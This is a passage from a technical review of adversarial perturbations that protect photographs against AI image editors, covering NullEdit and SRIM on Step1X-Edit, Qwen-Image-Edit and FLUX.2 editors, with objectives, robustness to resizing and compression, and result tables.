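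### Keeping the subject while the instruction fails

Huang and colleagues designed NullEdit to make the editor return the unedited photograph with less damage. They worked with Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, in which a vision-language model processes the photograph and instruction together, while an encoder separately supplies the photograph's appearance. NullEdit changes what the vision-language model passes on.

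Let $h(x,p)$ be that model's internal representation of photograph $x$ and instruction $p$, and let $p_0$ be an instruction that asks for no change. NullEdit minimises

$$\mathrm{Sim}\big(h(x+\delta,p),\,h(x,p)\big) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Sim}\big(h(x+\delta,p),\,h(x,p_0)\big)$$

where Sim is the average cosine similarity between matching tokens. This pushes the representation away from the requested edit and towards no edit. The balance is delicate. With $\lambda$ below 1, at least 93% of the outputs had no detectable face, and with $\lambda$ above 1 the edits mostly went through.

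They scored instruction-following and face similarity separately on 50 CelebA-HQ portraits with 12 instructions, using a budget of 16/255 for NullEdit:

| Protection | Step1X-Edit, instruction | Step1X-Edit, face | Qwen-Image-Edit, instruction | Qwen-Image-Edit, face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.592 | 0.455 | 0.964 | 0.556 |
| Encoder attack | −0.042 | 0.387 | 0.645 | 0.277 |
| DeContext | −0.230 | 0.141 | 0.552 | 0.254 |
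| NullEdit | −1.218 | 0.550 | −0.897 | 0.543 |

On Step1X-Edit, the encoder attack mainly weakened the instruction's effect. On Qwen-Image-Edit, it halved face similarity but left much of the instruction's effect intact. An image owner who attacks the encoder therefore can't count on the same kind of failure from every editor.

NullEdit weakened the instruction most and kept the face about as recognisable as in an ordinary edit, or more so. A face similarity of 0.55 can still mean the picture was left unedited, because Step1X-Edit alters faces even when the instruction asks for almost no change. Shen and colleagues measured only 0.62 with it for unprotected portraits and the instruction "a photo of this person".

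## SRIM: latent shifts that survive resizing on FLUX.2 editors

Most of the protections described so far assume that the editor receives the photograph at the size the owner prepared. Phone photographs usually have 10 megapixels or more, and editors shrink them before encoding. Guo and colleagues designed SRIM to withstand this resizing. Like EditShield, SRIM pushes the latent as far as possible from its original position, but it works on full-size photographs and current editors.

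### Shrinking by an unknown factor

Guo and colleagues assume that editors work at sizes between 0.25 and 4.2 megapixels. This fits FLUX.2, which has a maximum output of 4 megapixels according to Black Forest Labs. At these sizes, an editor could shrink each side of a 4096 by 3072 pixel photograph by any factor $s$ from 1.7 to 7.1, and the photograph's owner doesn't know the exact value.

Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels. Suppose each side shrinks by half and every new pixel is the average of a 2 by 2 block. A perturbation that raises two pixels in the block by 4 brightness steps and lowers the other two by 4 disappears, while one that raises all four by 4 survives at full strength. Optimising a perturbation at the photograph's full size does not favour changes that move the four pixels together.

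Guo and colleagues computed such full-size perturbations for 2-megapixel development photographs. The perturbations moved the latent strongly, but the edit LPIPS was only 0.157 without resizing, 0.077 at half size and 0.044 at a third.

They explain the decline by treating the perturbation as white noise, which has equal energy at every frequency. Shrinking by a factor of $s$ leaves only $1/s^2$ of that energy, so the perturbation's typical strength falls to $1/s$ of its original value. If edit LPIPS fell in proportion, it would be 0.079 at half size and 0.052 at a third. The first prediction is close, and the second is somewhat too high.

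In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) used 100 portraits to measure how halving each side of an image affects older protections. The edit LPIPS fell from 0.461 to 0.202 for DF-RAP, which protects faces against an earlier type of editor, but only from 0.383 to 0.323 for FaceLock, Wang and colleagues' method for portraits. Guo and colleagues cite this study as evidence that one halving removes most of the protection of existing methods, but that is true only of DF-RAP among these two.

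### The objective and the algorithm

Let $\mathcal{R}_s$ be the operation that shrinks each side by $s$, and let $\mathcal{E}_s(x) = \mathcal{E}(\mathcal{R}_s x)$ be the latent of the shrunken photograph. SRIM uses the relative latent deviation

$$D_s(\delta) = \frac{\|\mathcal{E}_s(x+\delta)-\mathcal{E}_s(x)\|_2}{\|\mathcal{E}_s(x)\|_2}$$

A value of 1 means the shift is as long as the original latent. Without the division, larger copies would tend to score higher simply because their latents contain more numbers.

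Unlike EditShield, SRIM transforms both copies, so resizing alone can't raise the deviation. The search therefore needs a random start.

The owner wants the photograph to be protected at whatever size the editor uses. SRIM therefore tries to maximise the deviation at the factor where it is smallest:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\min_{s\in[s_{\min},\,s_{\max}]} D_s(\delta)$$

The idea comes from *group distributionally robust optimisation*, which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) applies to training classifiers. That method minimises the loss on the group where it is highest instead of the average loss, and SRIM treats each image size as a group.

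Checking every size at every PGD step would be slow, so the program works on one size at a time:

1. It places *anchors*, a few fixed factors, across the range. Each is about 1.4 times the one before, and a 12-megapixel photograph has six.
2. It visits each anchor once. After that it draws anchor $k$ with a probability proportional to $e^{-r_k/\tau}$, where $r_k$ is a running average of the deviation at that anchor and $\tau$ is 0.1.
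3. It changes the chosen factor by up to about 10% at random and picks one of three resizing filters, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one exact size or filter.
4. It encodes one shrunken copy of the protected photograph, calculates $D_s$, and sets $r_k$ to 70% of its old value plus 30% of the new one.
5. It takes a PGD step on the full-size perturbation and clips the result to the budget.

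The program takes 200 of these steps and then rounds the picture to 8-bit values. If two anchors have running averages of 1.5 and 1.6, the program is about 2.7 times as likely to draw the anchor at 1.5. On 16 development photographs, the two anchors at the ends of the range received 48% of the steps; they would have received 33% if all anchors were equally likely. The anchor that shrinks the picture most received 29%.

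SRIM took 176 seconds on average to protect a photograph on one graphics card. Optimising at full size took 57 minutes for a 12.6-megapixel photograph, and most of the test photographs were too large to optimise this way in the card's 48 GB of memory.

### The latent and the edit respond to different frequencies

The highest frequency a pixel grid can represent is a pattern that repeats every two pixels. Low frequencies are broad patches of light, dark or colour. Guo and colleagues added random noise from one frequency band at a time to eight development photographs, each with a long side of 1,024 pixels, and ran the noisy images through a FLUX.2 editor.

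Noise moved the latent most at about 0.2 of the highest frequency, where the pattern repeats every 10 pixels. It changed the edit most at the lowest frequencies and had less effect as the frequency rose. A perturbation can therefore move the latent a long way at frequencies that have little effect on the edit.

One possible reason is that the encoder has to record fine texture to reconstruct the photograph, whereas an editor that repaints the image may replace much of that texture. An instruction such as "add a hat", which should leave most of the texture alone, might give a different result. The test also used random noise on only eight pictures.

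A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Guo and colleagues optimised SRIM's objective at a single size of about one megapixel, then enlarged the perturbation to fit the photograph. Shrinking their median photograph by a factor of 3 gives 1.26 megapixels, close to the size used in the optimisation. Yet the edit LPIPS at that factor was only 0.185, compared with 0.494 when they averaged the same objective over many sizes.

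If latent distance determined the damage, optimising for nearly the right size should have worked at least as well. A likely explanation is that only broad patterns survive in very small copies, so optimising for those copies produces broad patterns, which also disrupt the edits of larger copies. However, the study doesn't report the latent deviation at a factor of 3, so enlarging and clipping the perturbation may explain part of the gap.

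### Averaging over sizes

The usual way to make a perturbation withstand resizing is expectation over transformation, which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced to fool image classifiers. Here it maximises the average deviation across image sizes.

A wave that repeats every 30 pixels in the original photograph repeats every 10 pixels after shrinking by 3, where the latent is most sensitive, and about every 4 pixels after shrinking by 8, where the latent responds less. A wave that repeats every 80 pixels suits a factor of 8 better but moves the latent less at a factor of 3. A wave suited to a factor in the middle of the range also helps the neighbouring factors on both sides, while a factor at either end has neighbours on only one side. Maximising the average across factors therefore favours the middle of the range at the expense of the ends.

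Guo and colleagues also calculated how much protection an owner could hope for at the weakest size. They used a simplified model in which the encoder is linear and its sensitivity depends only on frequency. Let $\rho_s$ be the squared deviation at factor $s$, as a fraction of the largest value that a perturbation made for that factor alone could reach. With $S = s_{\max}/s_{\min}$, every perturbation satisfies

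$$\min_s \rho_s \le \frac{C_g}{\ln S}$$

where $C_g$ is larger if the latent responds to a wider band of frequencies. They also construct a perturbation that achieves at least

$$\rho_s \ge \frac{w}{2(\ln S+w)}$$

at every factor. Here $w$ is the width, on a logarithmic scale, of the band where the squared sensitivity is at least half its peak.

The guaranteed protection falls slowly as the range widens because it depends on the logarithm of $S$. For every photograph above 4.2 megapixels, Guo and colleagues' assumptions give $S = \sqrt{4.2/0.25} \approx 4.1$. Suppose the sensitive band spans a factor of four in frequency (an invented figure), so that $w = \ln 4$. The construction then guarantees a $\rho_s$ of 0.25, or half the maximum deviation. Doubling $S$ lowers the guaranteed deviation to about 45% of the maximum.

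These formulas describe the latent, so they guarantee nothing about the edit.

### Results on 160 photographs

The test set contained 160 photographs from the Unsplash collection, all 4,096 pixels wide. Guo and colleagues gave every protection a budget of 4/255 and used the snow and watercolour instructions. They shrank the photographs with a filter that none of the methods had used during optimisation. The table gives edit LPIPS on FLUX.2-klein 4B, the smallest of the three FLUX.2 editors they tested:

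| Protection | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 4 | s = 6 | s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mist, averaged over sizes | 0.323 | 0.319 | 0.307 | 0.274 | 0.192 |
| SRIM's objective, one size | 0.211 | 0.185 | 0.148 | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| SRIM's objective, averaged over sizes | 0.473 | 0.494 | 0.518 | 0.502 | 0.382 |
| SRIM | 0.463 | 0.487 | 0.514 | 0.515 | 0.466 |

Averaging was clearly weak only when the editor shrank the photograph most. At a factor of 2, it did slightly better than SRIM.

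The factor of 8 was also outside the intended range for at least half the photographs. The range reaches 8 only for photographs of 16 megapixels or more, and the median was 11.3 megapixels. Without that factor, the lowest score on this editor is 0.473 for averaging and 0.463 for SRIM. So SRIM's advantage here is mostly that it holds up better under very strong shrinking, including some it wasn't designed for.

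Most of that advantage seems to come from where the anchors are. Drawing the anchors almost equally often gave a worst-case score of 0.406 on 40 of the photographs, compared with 0.398 for the normal version and 0.360 for averaging over random sizes, so tracking the weakest size added nothing measurable. With six equally likely anchors, a sixth of the steps fall within about 10% of the largest factor, some of them beyond it, whereas drawing sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale puts only about 7% of the steps that close and none beyond it.

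The next table gives the worst-case edit LPIPS, meaning the lowest average across the factors tested on each editor:

| Editor | Mist, averaged over sizes | SRIM's objective, averaged over sizes | SRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein 4B | 0.192 | 0.382 | 0.463 |
| FLUX.2-klein 9B | 0.184 | 0.367 | 0.450 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.166 | 0.319 | 0.386 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.183 | 0.250 | 0.269 |

Mist scored highest of the published methods compared with SRIM, which also included PhotoGuard and the posterior collapse attack. SRIM's score was 2.3 to 2.4 times Mist's on the FLUX.2 editors and about 1.5 times Mist's on InstructPix2Pix.

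Simply averaging SRIM's objective over sizes produced roughly 70% or more of its lead on each editor. That objective is untargeted, like EditShield's, whereas Mist's is targeted. The results therefore favour EditShield's basic idea over a fixed target, provided the optimisation includes resizing. Guo and colleagues didn't test EditShield itself. They also left out attacks on the denoiser, such as DeContext, because these take much more compute and are specific to one editor, so SRIM's lead is only over other encoder attacks.

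### Transfer among the FLUX.2 editors

The three FLUX.2 editors share an encoder, so Guo and colleagues used the same protected files for all of them. According to *UltraDiff* (2026), this encoder shrinks each side of an image by a factor of 8 and uses 32 channels. A 512 by 512 image therefore has a latent of 64 × 64 × 32 = 131,072 numbers, twice as many as in Kontext. The smaller editors matter because strangers can run them at home. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]*, the klein family runs on consumer hardware with as little as 13 GB of graphics memory.

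At a factor of 8, SRIM's edit LPIPS was 0.466 on klein 4B, 0.450 on klein 9B and 0.386 on dev, which has 32 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues associate the decline with denoiser size. But dev also used 28 denoising steps with strong prompt guidance, while the klein editors used four steps without it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Grebe and colleagues tested transfer in the other direction with VETO. They optimised perturbations on a compressed version of FLUX.2-dev and reused them on klein 4B, where the share of edits that a vision-language model judged successful fell from 70% to 4%. VETO targets the denoiser's attention, but its gradient also passes through the shared encoder, so the result doesn't show which of the two made the transfer possible.

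A different encoder is a harder problem. Black Forest Labs trained the latent space of FLUX.2 from scratch, so a perturbation made for an older FLUX encoder may not work on it. An owner with access to both models can optimise the perturbation against them together. Grebe and colleagues did this for FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit with a budget of 12/255, and fewer than 2% of edits succeeded on FLUX.2 and 8% on FIBO-Edit.

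### Compression and other processing

Guo and colleagues processed the shrunken copies of 40 test photographs before editing them with FLUX.2-klein. The table gives the worst-case edit LPIPS over three factors:

| Processing | SRIM | Mist, averaged over sizes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| Gaussian blur, radius 1 | 0.284 | 0.113 |
| Encoding and decoding with the FLUX.2 autoencoder | 0.400 | 0.143 |
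| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.150 | 0.101 |
| Noise of 8/255, then JPEG, quality 75 | 0.077 | 0.070 |

JPEG compression removed more than 60% of SRIM's effect and left it slightly weaker than uncompressed Mist. Adding noise first removed nearly all of its lead. The images were compressed after they were shrunk, so compressing a full-size photograph could have a different effect. JPEG most readily discards fine detail, which makes up less of the editor's input if the photograph is shrunk afterwards.

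Passing the picture through the FLUX.2 autoencoder did not make SRIM less effective. This is less surprising, because SRIM optimises the perturbation to change that encoder's output. Someone else could use a different autoencoder, which the study didn't test.

Grebe and colleagues measured edit success instead of LPIPS, and found that VETO was even more fragile on FLUX.2. With a budget of 8/255, edits of protected pictures succeeded only 1% as often as edits of unprotected ones. This rose to 91% after they shrank the protected pictures by about a sixth and enlarged them again, and to 94% after JPEG compression at quality 71. In *PREEMPT*, Tang and Bharati (2026) call the effects of compression and blur minor, but they compared the processed photographs, not edits made from them.

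Including these operations in the optimisation, through expectation over transformation, helped. VETO's figures were then 9% after resizing, 49% after JPEG compression, and 55% after both in sequence, as often happens on social media. A budget of 16/255 reduced the last figure to 16% but made the perturbation much more visible. SRIM's optimisation contains no compression, so adding it is an obvious next experiment.

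### Changed edits and failed edits

SRIM's perturbation is more visible than Mist's or PhotoGuard's at the same budget. Guo and colleagues shrank the protected and clean photographs to one megapixel and measured the LPIPS between them. SRIM scored 0.207, while the averages over sizes were 0.153 for Mist and 0.067 for PhotoGuard. An editor that faithfully copied these marks would produce a different picture but keep the subject.

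Visibility explains at most part of SRIM's lead. With budgets adjusted so that the LPIPS between protected and clean photographs was 0.10, SRIM's worst-case edit LPIPS was 0.341, compared with 0.159 for the best published rival. At a budget of 2/255, SRIM scored 0.336, while no published rival exceeded 0.246 at 8/255.

The worst-case objective is based on the assumption that an edit fails once the latent deviation passes some threshold. Guo and colleagues don't estimate that threshold, so we can't tell how many edits failed at an LPIPS of 0.463 or 0.386. Their worst case is also an average over photographs, so some may have had much less protection.

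Guo and colleagues used only two instructions and did not measure whether the subject remained recognisable or whether the editor followed the instruction. Grebe and colleagues' human raters rejected most FLUX.2 edits of images perturbed with EditShield's objective, but those images were 512 by 512 pixels and the perturbation budget was twice SRIM's. Nobody has made the same check on full-size photographs after an editor has shrunk them. Half of Guo and colleagues' photographs came from a category showing people, so running a face-recognition network on their existing edits could partly show whether the subjects remained recognisable.
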